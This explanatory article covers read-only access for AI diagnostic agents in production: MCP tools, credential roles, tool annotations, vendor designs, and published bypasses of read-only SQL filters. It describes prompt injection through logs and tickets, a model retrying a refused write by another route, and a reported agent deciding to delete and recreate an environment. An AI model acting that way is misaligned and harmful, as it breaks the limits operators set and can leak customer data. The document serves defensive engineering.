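# Read-only production access for diagnostic AI agents and its hidden risks

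## What diagnostic agents do and how read-only access is set up

A diagnostic agent is an AI system that uses tools to investigate a fault in a running service and report the likely cause. Engineers also call it a triage agent or an "AI SRE", after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping software services running. Because it works on production, the live systems and data that serve real customers, many teams start by letting it read but not change anything. "Read-only" can mean a firm restriction on the account the agent uses, or only a sentence in its instructions, which gives much weaker protection.

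### From alarm to diagnosis

A running service keeps records of its work, called telemetry. Logs are lines of text that a program writes as it runs, metrics are numbers measured at intervals, and a trace records the path of one customer's request through every program that handles it. Monitoring software compares the metrics with limits that engineers set. When a metric crosses its limit, the software raises an alarm and pages whoever is on call. The alarm usually gives little information beyond the symptom.

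For example, an online shop's checkout might slow down at 2 a.m. Nearly every checkout normally finishes within a second, but now many take nine seconds. Three systems matter to the investigation.

- **PostgreSQL** is the shop's database, and it keeps customers, orders and stock as rows in tables. Programs read and change those rows by sending it statements in the query language SQL.
- **Kubernetes** runs the shop's programs, each packed in a container, across a cluster of machines, and starts a replacement when one dies. People and programs inspect or change the cluster by sending requests to its API server.
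- **The central log store** gathers the log lines from every program into one searchable place. An engineer can look there for all checkout errors of the past hour without logging in to any machine.

Nobody knows it yet, but the cause is a nightly job that imports stock figures. A new version went live at 1:50, locked rows in the stock table and never released them. Every checkout has to reduce a stock count, so checkouts for the products in those rows wait.

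The language model inside the agent cannot access any of the three systems directly. It writes a request for a tool, ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose its next request. In the shop, the agent might first search the logs to find when the trouble started, and see that checkout has been reporting database timeouts since 1:52. It then checks the cluster's records for changes just before that and finds the new stock import at 1:50. Finally, it checks the database's list of sessions, or open connections, which shows the import holding a lock and forty checkout sessions queued behind it. The agent reports the import as the likely cause and proposes ending the import's session and restoring the old version. Both steps are changes, so a read-only agent leaves them to the engineer.

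Meesala (2026), in *7 Essential Guardrails for Building AI SRE Agents*, argues that such a report should present its evidence in order and list what is missing. The sample report attributes the problem to a configuration change that cut the lifetime of cached data from 300 seconds to 5. The share of requests that the cache could answer then fell from 96% to 42%, database processor load rose to 92%, and checkout slowed three minutes later. The report lists a trace of a failed checkout as missing evidence. This is one engineer's advice, based on an agent that Meesala built and tried on simulated services with deliberately injected faults. Meesala gives no success rate and mentions watching the agent be confidently wrong.

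A diagnostic agent needs access to production because the evidence often exists only there. A test copy of an online shop may run the same code, but it won't have forty customers waiting on a database lock. Restarting the production database would clear the lock but also destroy the evidence of it.

A team can set up a diagnostic agent without buying a special product. The coding agents engineers already use, such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, can investigate a Kubernetes cluster, according to *Before you evaluate an AI SRE, give your existing agent context* (2026), a post from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. An agent that an engineer starts in a terminal can often do whatever the engineer's logins allow there. A team may therefore have an agent in production before anyone has decided how much access it should have.

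### Three common grants

Each of the shop's systems uses a credential and a role to decide what a caller may do. The credential is a password, token or key that identifies the caller. The role is a named set of permissions that the system attaches to that credential, and the system checks every request against it. A read-only credential has a role without permission to change anything, so the target system itself refuses writes.

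For the database, an administrator creates a role that can run SELECT, the SQL statement for reading rows, but not INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE, the usual statements for changing them. If the grant covers all the shop's tables, the agent can read every order, including the customer's name and address. The 2 a.m. fault involves a lock, so the agent doesn't need customers' addresses to diagnose it. It does need to see the statements involved. It can work out which session is blocking which, but PostgreSQL hides the text of other roles' statements until the administrator adds a monitoring role such as `pg_monitor`. The nine things Meesala lists as worth letting an agent read include error rates, recent logs, deployment history and the number of database connections in use, but no table of customer records.

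For the cluster, the administrator defines a role by listing verbs, which are Kubernetes' names for permitted actions. The usual diagnostic role has `get`, which fetches one object, and `list`, which fetches all objects of a kind. Many also include `watch`, which streams changes as they happen. The administrator leaves out permission on the `pods/exec` resource, which is needed to run commands inside a container. In the shop, the agent can now see that the stock import changed version at 1:50. It can also see that the checkout containers are healthy and have not restarted, which rules out a crash. It cannot open a shell inside a checkout container to test the database connection, as an engineer might.

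Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises administrators to grant permissions within a single namespace (a named compartment of the cluster) where possible. It also advises against wildcards, because a wildcard also covers object types added to the cluster later. Even a role that follows this advice needs careful review, because some permissions that sound read-only reveal passwords or let the holder run commands.

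Log-only access gives the agent a credential for the log store but not for the database or the cluster. In the shop's logs, the agent finds the timeouts from 1:52 and a line recording the start of the import, but not the line that normally records its end. This is enough to suspect the import, but the agent can confirm the lock only if PostgreSQL is set to log long waits for locks. Log-only access opens the fewest systems of any of the grants, but logs contain whatever programmers chose to write in them, which sometimes includes customers' details.

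Teams often combine the grants. An agent with all three could solve the shop's problem in minutes, but it would also have a view of the business that few employees have.

### How a query travels from the model to production

In many set-ups, an MCP server holds the credential, and the model itself seldom does. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that looks after the protocol, distinguishes the host, the application the user works with; the client, a connector inside the host that communicates with a single server; and the server, which provides the tools and data.

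Versions of the specification take their names from dates. The current one is that of 28 July 2026, and Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026), in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, put the next at 30 March 2027. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the current version that governs tools, lays down the exchange:

1. The client asks the server for its list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description and a definition of the inputs the tool accepts.
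2. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
3. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.
4. The client passes the result to the model.

Suppose the shop's server offers a tool named `run_query`. When a call arrives, the server logs in to PostgreSQL with a password from its own configuration and runs the SQL. PostgreSQL checks the permissions of the role the server logged in as, regardless of whether an agent, a script or a person wrote the statement. If that role owns the database, the agent can do anything the owner can, unless the server blocks the statement.

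The specification recommends that clients pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is sensible for a mistyped date, but a model that receives an error for a refused write may also try to reach the same result another way. A control that blocks nine attempts in ten therefore gives weak protection against a model that can keep trying.

### Four places to enforce read-only

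A team can block writes at four points between the model and the data.

| Where the rule sits | What refuses the write | What must fail for a write to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model, by not attempting it | The model misjudges a command or follows a contrary instruction |
| Tools on offer, or a flag on them | The MCP server or the client | A tool does more than its name or flag promises |
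| Filter on each query | The code that inspects the query | The filter takes a writing statement for a reading one |
| Credential | PostgreSQL, the Kubernetes API server or the log store | The role allows too much, the agent obtains another credential, or the target has a flaw |

A one-sentence instruction can tell an agent not to write, but compliance then depends entirely on the model's judgment. Meesala objects to pairing such an instruction with a tool that runs any shell command, because "only run safe commands" still leaves the model to choose correctly every time. The model can make an honest mistake, or it can be misled by the logs it reads, which contain text from outside, such as whatever a stranger typed into the shop's address form. Prompt injection is text placed in data an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction, and it competes directly with the instruction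 not to write.

If the server offers no tools that write, the model cannot request a write, so read-only access does not depend on the model's choices. Meesala recommends narrow tools that each answer one approved question, such as a tool that takes a service's name and a number of minutes and returns the recent deployments. The specification also lets a server list different tools depending on the caller's authorisation, so one server can show an engineer twenty tools and an agent six. The Agentic AI Foundation gives GitHub's set-up for agent workflows as a public example. In that set-up, the MCP server runs read-only, a separate job with its own permissions carries out writes, and a gateway controls which tools an agent sees.

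This scheme works poorly for databases. A query tool is useful because it accepts any SQL, but that includes DELETE as well as SELECT. Many database servers therefore come with a read-only tool flag, a setting in the software between the agent and its target that is meant to block writes even if the credential allows them. The flag protects the database only as far as that software enforces it, and some database tools have failed to do so.

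Such a flag often relies on a filter, though a team can also write its own. The filter checks each query before it reaches the target and rejects anything that looks like a change. It might admit only statements that begin with SELECT or, for the cluster, only commands that fetch and describe objects. The filter has to predict from the text what the target will do. Because it only approximates how PostgreSQL interprets SQL, it can misclassify a statement that makes a change as a read and let it through.

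PostgreSQL checks whether a credential's role has permission for an operation and returns an error if it doesn't, so this restriction doesn't depend on predicting what a request will do. It holds even if the model is fooled, the tool is mislabelled or the filter misses something. This makes the credential the strongest of the four places to restrict access, and the Agentic AI Foundation treats it as the baseline, holding that a server's token should give access only to what its tools need. The restriction can still fail if an administrator grants more than intended, or if a read-only agent finds the password for a more privileged role somewhere it can read.

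A team can combine all four controls. A set-up should be judged by which of them would still hold if the others were gone. Using MCP does not determine this. Meesala describes it as a clean way to define tools and "not a security boundary by itself", because the boundary depends on what the server exposes, which credentials it holds and which requests it refuses.

### The read-only annotation in MCP

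The Model Context Protocol has its own read-only marker, which is easy to mistake for a control. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach annotations to a tool, which are short labels describing how the tool behaves. Under the protocol's schema, setting the `readOnlyHint` label to true means the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false. A related label, `destructiveHint`, defaults to true, so a client that follows the rules assumes an unlabelled tool may make changes, including destructive ones. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to these labels in the July version.

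*Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the Model Context Protocol's C# documentation, gives a more exact definition. A read-only tool creates, updates and deletes nothing in any system, and has no side effects "beyond computational resource usage". That exception is important for diagnosis because a query that reads enough to slow the shop's database further still counts as read-only.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The schema adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from servers they do not trust. The specification leaves clients to decide which servers to trust. According to a blog post on annotations by the project's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026), most clients in practice trust any server that somebody has installed.

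This weakness came up during the original review, when Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag that could not be trusted. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

Clients most often use read-only annotations to decide when to interrupt a person. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but an engineer who must approve forty queries at 2 a.m. gains little from having an agent. A client can therefore run tools marked read-only without asking and show a dialog for the rest. This is reasonable when the team runs the server itself and has checked the labels. However, the maintainers report that many servers ship with no annotations and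 that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. About 17% of users switch on GitHub's read-only mode, the closest thing to the idea that the maintainers find in production.

The maintainers note that a server can set the hint to mark a tool read-only and delete files anyway, and they tell client developers to rely on deterministic controls for actual guarantees. A wrong label can leave a team worse off than no label. Suppose the shop's `run_query` tool carries `readOnlyHint: true` while the server behind it logs in as the owner of the database. A cautious client would normally stop and show the engineer each statement, but it skips that step because of the label, and a DELETE reaches PostgreSQL under a role that permits it.

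## The main views on how much a diagnostic agent should be allowed to read

Most engineers who write about diagnostic agents agree that a new one should not be able to change production, but they disagree about how much protection that restriction gives. Some think it makes direct access safe enough to start with. Others accept direct access only when the target system itself blocks writes. Some think the main danger lies in what the agent reads, and some would not let an agent query production directly at all. These views overlap, and Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, have published material supporting more than one.

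### Read access as the starting authority

The case for direct read-only access is that an agent can investigate a fault without changing anything. In the online shop whose checkout slowed at 2 a.m., the agent searched logs, cluster records and database sessions. If it had blamed the wrong job, the engineer could have ignored the report, whereas restarting the wrong database would have left the engineer with a second fault to repair. Meesala's article on the developer site DZone puts read-only access first among its guardrails and warns against granting broad write access too early.

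The fullest account of such a deployment is *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), from Amazon's Kiro team, which makes an AI coding tool and runs the servers that carry customers' requests to AI models. The agent is built on the team's own command-line product. A program watches the ticket queues and starts one agent session per ticket. The agent uses MCP servers to reach logs, tickets, release pipelines, code review, Slack and the team's AWS accounts, which it enters as ReadOnly. It also has an index of 107 playbooks and opens the full text of one only when a ticket matches.

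Somarouthu's argument for trusting the agent starts with the fact that 96.9% of its tool calls are reads, which Somarouthu calls safe and reversible. The team can put a check on the rest. One Sunday at 2:33 a.m., an alarm fired for a model's responses stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, linking each claim to the query behind it. It had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a capacity-scaling problem and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the diagnosis and decided what to do.

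A week earlier, the agent had handled an alarm that looked like a capacity shortage across a whole model. It matched every error to the routing record for the same request to find which isolated group of servers, which the team calls a serving cell, had handled it. Two cells accounted for 96.5% of the errors. Somarouthu reports no errors in the other cells, so the remaining 3.5% presumably had no matching record. The agent then used its ReadOnly credentials to test whether the cells had uneven quotas, and the check exposed a bug in a system that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu says an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

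The agent's ReadOnly accounts don't let it repair what it finds, and the engineer decides whether to escalate. The agent may draft a new playbook after an unfamiliar incident, but people review the draft. The team also had to tighten control over what the agent remembers, because each stored correction goes into every later session and the software that captures those corrections once accepted whatever text was pending.

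Amazon is reporting on its own product here, and the team chose which two investigations to describe. The 96.9% figure partly reflects the set-up, because an agent with ReadOnly accounts can make few other calls there. Each call also counts equally in the figure, whether it requests one metric or thousands of customers' routing records. The matching of errors to cells is better evidence, because the agent found the pattern only because it could read widely, and nobody could have told it beforehand which records would matter.

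Other companies also start with read-only access because letting an agent act is risky. LegalZoom, an online legal services company, keeps its incident agent read-only by default when it runs unsupervised. It doesn't use the write-and-approve procedure for incidents at all, because it can't count on an approval request reaching someone on Slack at the right moment. Similarly, Junghun Kim, an engineer at the games publisher Krafton, said in TechTarget's *Datadog shops* that AI still makes wrong judgments during incidents and that some actions are hard to roll back. Krafton cut its average repair time from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, but Kim credits the incident platform that people built rather than "some sort of AI magic".

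In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates language models as superhuman at reading logs and traces but weak at telling cause from correlation. This supports letting an agent read and leaving the decision to a person. It also weakens the claim that a bad diagnosis does no harm, because a tired engineer can ignore a wrong report only after recognising that it is wrong.

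### Read-only access that the credential enforces

A second group of engineers would let an agent read production as long as its role lacks permission to write. They do not rely on instructions, tool labels or query filters to prevent writes. AWS and Datadog have both published findings on database tools whose read-only setting did not stop writes.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's internal use of AI coding tools had triggered at least two outages, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. One anonymous source said a Kiro agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon acknowledged only one outage, in December 2025, which affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role, which it said could have caused the same problem with any developer tool. It neither confirmed nor denied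 that an agent had deleted anything. This was a coding agent with permission to make changes, so the case is weak evidence about diagnostic agents. But by Amazon's account, the control that failed was the role, and Amazon has since required peer review for production access.

A read-only role also gives little protection if the agent can use a different credential. Engineers who use AWS from a terminal often keep several profiles in one configuration file, each for a different role. Choosing the read-only profile for an agent only sets a default, and the agent can still name the administrator's profile in a command. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* (2026) recommends a separate configuration file that holds only the agent's profiles, and an empty credentials file so that the software has no other credentials to fall back on. The engineer then starts the agent with those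 files and asks it to list the profiles it can see, to check that the administrator's profile is not among them.

Cloud and database companies now offer ways to limit an agent's role. For agents that run on a company's own servers, AWS describes temporary credentials with a session policy, which can only narrow what the role allows during that session. In separate guidance, AWS recommends giving every agent role a permission boundary, which limits the permissions that anyone can later attach to it. It also suggests basing the role's permissions on logs of what the agent has used.

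Snowflake, which sells a cloud database, has built a similar limit on permissions for agent sessions. An administrator can apply it to the whole organisation or to particular users, according to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents*. This would help when an agent uses an employee's login, because the employee could keep full permissions while the agent's session had fewer. So far, Snowflake offers the feature only to selected accounts, as a private preview.

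Strict enforcement answers the question of whether the agent can write. A role can refuse every write and still return every customer's address.

### Reading as the exposure

Security engineers often start with a different harm, the disclosure of information. A team can restore a deleted table from a backup, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address. It can replace a leaked password, but only once it knows about the leak. On this view, it is a mistake to call reads reversible just because they leave the database unchanged.

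Microsoft engineers, writing about agents that operate production systems, name three classes of attack: bypassing the software that surrounds the model, extracting sensitive information, and disrupting production. A read-only credential can prevent much of the disruption but not the extraction. The engineers add that any channel the agent reads may contain text from someone the team does not trust. They cite a publicly reported case in which an attacker steered a coding agent into reading the settings of a running process, where it found a live API key. They also stress that agents can do damage with no attacker involved.

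Budichenko (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides for a conference of site reliability engineers, describes an attacker who gets an application to write a malicious instruction to its logs. The agent reads the instruction during the next incident, follows it, and gives away keys or customer data. Budichenko also cites a 540% rise in prompt injection attacks in 2025; the slide gives no source, but the argument doesn't depend on that figure. The risk depends on whether a single agent has access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send information out.

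Many read-only agents have such an outward channel. Kiro's agent posts to tickets and works with Slack. In its security documentation as of June 2026, AWS stated that its own diagnostic agent's tools could not change resources but could open tickets and support cases. AWS also warned that the agent does not filter personal information from its summaries, so customers cannot assume that read-only access protects this information. It asked customers to redact personal information before it enters the logs and made them responsible for keeping hostile text out of connected data sources.

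On-call engineers can already read all this, so a natural objection is that an agent should be allowed to as well. The shop's engineer could open the orders table at 2 a.m. without anyone treating it as an incident. But an engineer usually looks at a few rows and does not follow instructions found in a log. An agent may run on every alert, read far more text and send it to a model that another company operates. Whether these differences matter depends on what the agent can reach, which the label "read-only" does not specify.

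### A controlled layer between agent and production

Some engineers would not let the agent write its own queries. The training company KodeKloud gives the rule in *Least privilege for AI agents*: "Every parameter your tool accepts should be a value, not an instruction." The shop's `run_query` tool breaks this rule because it accepts any SQL. The shop could replace it with a tool like `show_blocking_sessions`, which would run one fixed query and return which session is blocking which. An attacker who took over the model still couldn't fetch the orders table, because no tool would return it.

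explain-analyze's *Your Alert Triage Doesn't Need an Autonomous Agent* goes further and takes the investigation out of the model's hands. Ordinary software sorts each alert by urgency and runs a matching playbook of fixed queries, and the model only summarises the results. PostgreSQL's list of sessions has about thirty columns per row. A playbook can keep four of them, shorten long query text and give the model about a hundred bytes where an agent would have taken in ten kilobytes. The urgency of the alert also decides what the playbook may touch. A serious page can set off queries to a read replica, a continuously updated copy of the database that accepts no writes from clients, while a routine ticket looks up written instructions and reads nothing live. The model has no part in setting that scope.

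This design reduces exposure and load, but one of the four columns in the example is the text of each query, which can contain customers' details if the application writes them directly into its SQL. A replica also has its own list of sessions. In the shop, it would not show the forty checkouts waiting on the main database, so an agent following a playbook confined to replicas would miss the lock.

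A copy of the production database can still expose personal data if the agent can query it freely. *How we cut engineering triage time by 80% with AI-Powered observability*, by the recruiting software company Metaview, describes such an arrangement. A coding agent called Devin searches the company's logs and has read-only access to a PostgreSQL replica, and written playbooks require it to support its conclusions with logs, traces and timestamps. Metaview reports an 80% cut in triage time, which was previously 30 to 45 minutes per incident. The replica refuses writes and keeps the agent's queries off the live database, but unless Metaview masks the data, it holds the same personal details as the original.

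The strongest objection to fixed queries is that someone has to think of them in advance. Kiro's agent traced errors to two serving cells by combining records in a way the alarm had not suggested. Somarouthu reports that the team's rate-limit playbook gained its check of individual cells on the same night as a new kind of incident. Free investigation found that step before the playbook made it routine. KodeKloud calls a read-only agent the default and sufficient for most triage, which also leaves room for an agent that reads more widely.

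### What published designs allow by default

Microsoft and AWS document the permissions their commercial diagnostic agents start with. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes the rules for the company's internal agents. The three designs compare as follows.

| Design | What the agent can read at the start | How the agent can make a change | View it comes closest to |
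|---|---|---|---|
| Azure SRE Agent at its default level | Resource properties, logs and metrics in the resource groups the customer selects | It can close alerts itself; for most other changes it borrows an administrator's permissions | Direct read access as the starting authority |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Descriptions of resources across AWS services, logs, and Kubernetes objects if connected | It can open tickets; other changes need a separate role and approval each time | Read-only access that the credential enforces |
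| Google's internal agents | Monitoring data, logs, change records and service dependencies | Through a safety gateway, with human approval for critical operations | Direct read access, with a controlled layer for changes |

Microsoft gives Azure SRE Agent its own identity, which has no permissions until the customer selects resource groups, the folders Azure customers use to organize their systems. The default permission level is Reader, which Microsoft recommends as the safest place to start. Even at this level, the agent can do more than read. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* lists three reading roles that every agent receives, along with Monitoring Contributor, which covers the whole subscription and lets the agent acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings. In the shop, such an agent could close an alert about the checkout without being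 able to restart the checkout itself.

When a Reader agent lacks permission for an action, it can ask an administrator to lend theirs for that one operation. Microsoft restricts this to people with a particular administrator role and a work account, and the agent returns to its own identity afterwards. What the agent can change therefore depends on the approving administrator's permissions and how carefully that person reads the request.

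Azure's design also has elements of a controlled layer. Microsoft says that tools run in an isolated virtual machine, a proxy limits their outgoing traffic to known services, and a separate service issues short-lived credentials without exposing them to the model. Microsoft calls credential theft "structurally impossible" under this design. That claim can apply only to the agent's own credentials, since a password that a programmer wrote into a log would still reach the model in the query result. Microsoft discards raw query results when a conversation ends, but it keeps the conversation until someone deletes it.

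By default, AWS lets its agent read descriptions of resources but withholds much of the data stored in them. When a customer turns on the agent, AWS attaches a ready-made policy of read-only permissions for investigating the account. For Kubernetes, the agent gets a read-only view policy that the customer can limit to chosen namespaces, according to AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent*.

Takayama (2026), an engineer who tracks the policy month by month, lists the permissions customers must add themselves in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*. These include permission to read files in S3 storage, rows in DynamoDB tables and application settings in Systems Manager, and to decrypt protected data. This default is more cautious than read access to everything. But the policy has included permission to read log events since June 2026, so personal details that programmers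 log can reach the agent without any extra grant.

The default permissions also change. Takayama counts nine versions of the policy between 26 March and 2 July 2026, and the two most recent added permissions without removing any. Access to details of dedicated network connections, for example, moved from the optional list to the default. AWS updates a managed policy in place for every customer who uses it, so an agent can gain access without anyone at the customer's company approving the change. A team that wants fixed permissions has to write its own policy, which AWS advises limiting to read-only permissions and, where possible, to named resources.

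In one test, Takayama deliberately gave the agent administrator permissions and asked it to count records in a log table using Athena, AWS's tool for running SQL on stored files. The query scanned about 6.25 gigabytes in 68.5 seconds, then failed because Athena has to write its result to a storage bucket and could not. AWS's own limits on the agent apparently blocked the write despite the administrator role. The investigator got no usable result, although the scan had still consumed resources.

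In August 2026 AWS gave its agent the ability to make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, found that the feature is not configured by default. A customer has to register a second role and switch on agent actions, and a person must approve every change. AWS then issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation. It does not let the agent delete resources even with approval, because it holds that people should do that with their own credentials. In Takayama's trial, the agent repaired a network route after approval but could not restore a missing firewall rule, because that operation was not on AWS's supported list. The standard role for changes permits nearly everything outside identity and account management, so restricting the agent depends largely on the narrower temporary credentials.

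Smaller teams can start from a free template. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a set-up kit on GitHub that turns a team's past incidents into playbooks and sets up Claude, the company's AI model, with read-only access. The kit follows the same starting rule as Azure, but the team supplies the credentials and so decides how strictly to enforce it.

### Google's rules for its own agents

Google's published account, by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, covers agents that can repair faults as well as find them, and sets out five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, people do everything by hand. At the next, software monitors and investigates, but a person approves and carries out every change. At higher levels, an agent can make changes with approval, then make certain well-defined changes without it, and finally manage a whole incident. An agent moves up a level only for limited kinds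 of fault, and only after enough success on cases that human experts have checked.

AI Alert, which is read-only, is the tool closest to a plain diagnostic agent. It intercepts an alarm before an engineer sees it and has about two minutes to query monitoring systems, logs and change records in parallel. It then attaches its findings to the alarm, with links to the data. A more powerful agent, AI Operator, proposes repairs for critical operations and makes repairs itself for minor incidents.

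Google gives each agent its own identity and grants the permissions it needs on demand, rather than letting it use the standing credentials of the engineers who built it. Rate limits and automatic cut-offs stop an agent that gets stuck in a loop or uses too many resources. Any change must pass through a gateway, which does a dry run and checks that the action relates to an open incident. If the risk looks high, the gateway sends the request to a person. Engineers can also halt every agent's actions at once.

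Google applies these controls most strictly to changes. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser, lists continuous access to production data among the company's design principles, because agents need it to make correct decisions. It also holds agents to the same security and privacy requirements as people. Google therefore combines broad read access with strong agent identities. On-demand permissions can coexist with continuous data access, but a company copying the design would still have to decide which data its agents may always see.

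Google also tested read-only help from an AI system that suggests a likely cause to the engineer. In A/B testing, which compares incidents handled with and without a tool, the suggestions cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. This is Google's own result, but a controlled comparison is stronger evidence than Kiro's selected investigations. Google reports a cut of about 44% for AI-generated dashboards, though only for incidents those dashboards support.

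### Where the views part

The disagreement about enforcement is the easiest to settle by testing. A tester can send a write through the tool and check whether the target refuses it even when the tool's own read-only setting fails. The dispute over secrets depends on whether a read-only role can reach a password or key that grants more access than the role does. If it can, the agent may be able to use that credential to write.

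Customer data is a separate concern because personal details do harm when they reach the wrong person, even if they give no access to other systems. A team needs to know which records the agent reads, which companies receive them and whether outsiders can influence what the agent does with them. Load matters because the agent's reads use the same processors, disks and connections that serve customers, and the agent is often investigating because the database is already slow.

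Diagnostic need affects the other four. The case for letting agents read freely becomes much weaker if they can find the right cause nearly as often with fixed queries, replicas and redacted logs as with open access. But if diagnosing hard faults depends on connections like the one Kiro's agent found between errors and serving cells, narrower access will leave some of those faults unexplained.

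## Whether a read-only setting on a database tool stops writes

If an agent asks the shop's `run_query` tool to delete an order while the tool's read-only flag is on, it will usually get an error, but one such error doesn't prove that the flag stops all writes. Since 2024, security researchers have found ways past such flags in several database tools, including tools from Anthropic and AWS. In most of these cases, the database itself would have rejected the query if the tool had logged in with a narrower role.

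A database tool can try to enforce a read-only setting by checking the query's first word, searching the query for forbidden words, analysing its structure, or running it in a database mode that blocks writes. Each method is stronger than the one before, but each relies on an assumption that fails in some cases. Most of the flaws described here have a CVE number, which identifies them in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of 10.

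### Checking that the query begins with SELECT

ExecuteAutomation's database server, a free MCP server for PostgreSQL and other databases, offered a tool called `read_query` that rejected any text not beginning with SELECT. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains why this check can let writes through. The library that carries queries from the server to PostgreSQL accepts several statements in one piece of text, so a write can follow a harmless SELECT. A SELECT can also call a function that makes changes.

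Liran Tal, who reported the flaw, demonstrated the second problem by starting a long-running query, finding it in the list of sessions through the read-only tool, and using the same tool to end it. CVE-2025-59333, published on 16 September 2025, rates the flaw's severity at 8.1 and lists no fixed version. It recommends that developers refuse chained statements and require users to set narrow permissions in the database.

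The security company Akamai found similar checks when it reviewed about 300 official MCP servers with an automated tool. The server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database, checked only that a query began with SELECT. It also required no login for network connections, so anyone who could reach it could query any table. StarTree, the company behind the server, added an optional login in October 2025, which reduces the risk but leaves the weak check in place. The server for Apache Doris, another database, checked only the first part of each query and put a database name in front of it without checking the name. Apache issued a patch on 30 December 2025. Akamai reported flaws in only three projects, and the flaw in one of them was unrelated to SQL checks, though an automated review of that many servers may have missed others.

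### Blocking listed words

A blocklist rejects any query that contains a word such as INSERT or DROP anywhere in its text. Its author has to list every command and function that can change something, and the search has to match each one however the query spells it.

AWS's MCP server for PostgreSQL is read-only by default and relied on such a list to enforce this. On 4 September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) disclosed that the list was incomplete, so a crafted query could change data despite the read-only setting. An attacker without a login could exploit this by placing SQL in content that a legitimate user later handled through the server, such as a support ticket that an agent reads.

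HOL's *CVE-2026-85787* compares the versions before and after the repair to show what the list had missed. The list blocked SET, which changes a session's settings, but let through a function that does the same thing, because the search matched "set" only as a separate word. Quotation marks around a function's name could also hide it from the search. The list also lacked a family of functions that make the database connect to other servers. On a cloud machine, those functions could contact the internal address that issues the machine's credentials. HOL adds that serious damage would also require a database role with too many permissions.

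AWS disclosed a worse flaw in the same server five days later. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026), a query could run operating system commands on the database's machine through a PostgreSQL feature that passes data to another program. This affected only databases that customers run themselves, and only if the server logged in as a superuser, a role that skips nearly all permission checks, or had explicit permission to run programs. Customers whose server used an ordinary role were safe from this flaw even on the old version.

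Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws. HOL dates the release to 25 June 2026, ten weeks before the first bulletin, so customers who updated promptly already had the fix when AWS announced the problem.

AWS's MySQL server had a similar weakness. Comments inside a statement could hide a forbidden command from the read-only check. AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) calls the read-only mode a "best-effort safeguard", says the effective boundary is the MySQL user's permissions, and tells customers not to rely on the flag alone.

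Combining a blocklist with a first-word check does not stop writes that both checks miss. ProxySQL, a program that passes queries on to MySQL and PostgreSQL, used this combination in its read-only tool for agents. According to OSV's *ProxySQL MCP run_sql_readonly executes side-effecting MySQL multi-statements despite read-only contract*, the tool checked the text as a whole and then sent it over a connection that accepted several statements. A query could begin with SELECT and then rename a table, because the blocklist did not include renaming. Sawicki, who found the flaw, repeated the test on three later releases and renamed the table each time. The blocklist also omitted MySQL's commands for changing settings, locking tables and ending connections.

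### Parsing the query against an allowlist

A tool can use a parser to break a query into its parts, compare them with a list of permitted ones, and refuse any query that contains something else. This is safer than a blocklist because it also refuses commands that the tool's author forgot to consider. But it works only if the tool checks every place where a dangerous part can appear and its parser interprets SQL exactly as the database does.

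Postgres MCP Pro, a free server that gives agents database health checks and tuning advice, has a restricted mode for production that combines an allowlist with read-only transactions. According to OSV's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* (4 September 2026), the tool did not check the names of functions in the FROM clause. That clause usually names the tables a query reads, but PostgreSQL also accepts functions there. The parser labels such a function differently, and the tool let it through. An attacker could call a function that reads files on the database's machine.

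This flaw exposes data rather than changing it, but the exposed files could include passwords and encryption keys. *Postgres MCP Pro Restricted-Mode Bypass Exposes the Gap in AI Database Security* (Callahan, 2026) gives its severity as 9.2. George Chen reported the flaw on 6 June, but in early September the fix was still awaiting review and no patched release was available. Callahan advises users to give the server a database role without access to the machine's files, which would block the attack without a patch.

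### Running the query in a read-only transaction

A transaction is a group of statements that a database applies together or not at all. It ends with COMMIT, which keeps the changes, or ROLLBACK, which discards them. PostgreSQL can open a transaction as read-only and refuse any INSERT, UPDATE or DELETE on an ordinary table until the transaction ends. PostgreSQL then determines what counts as a write, but the tool has to prevent the query from ending the transaction early.

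Anthropic published a reference server for PostgreSQL as an example of how to build an MCP server. For each call, the server took an open connection from a pool shared by all its callers, began a read-only transaction, ran the query, rolled back the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

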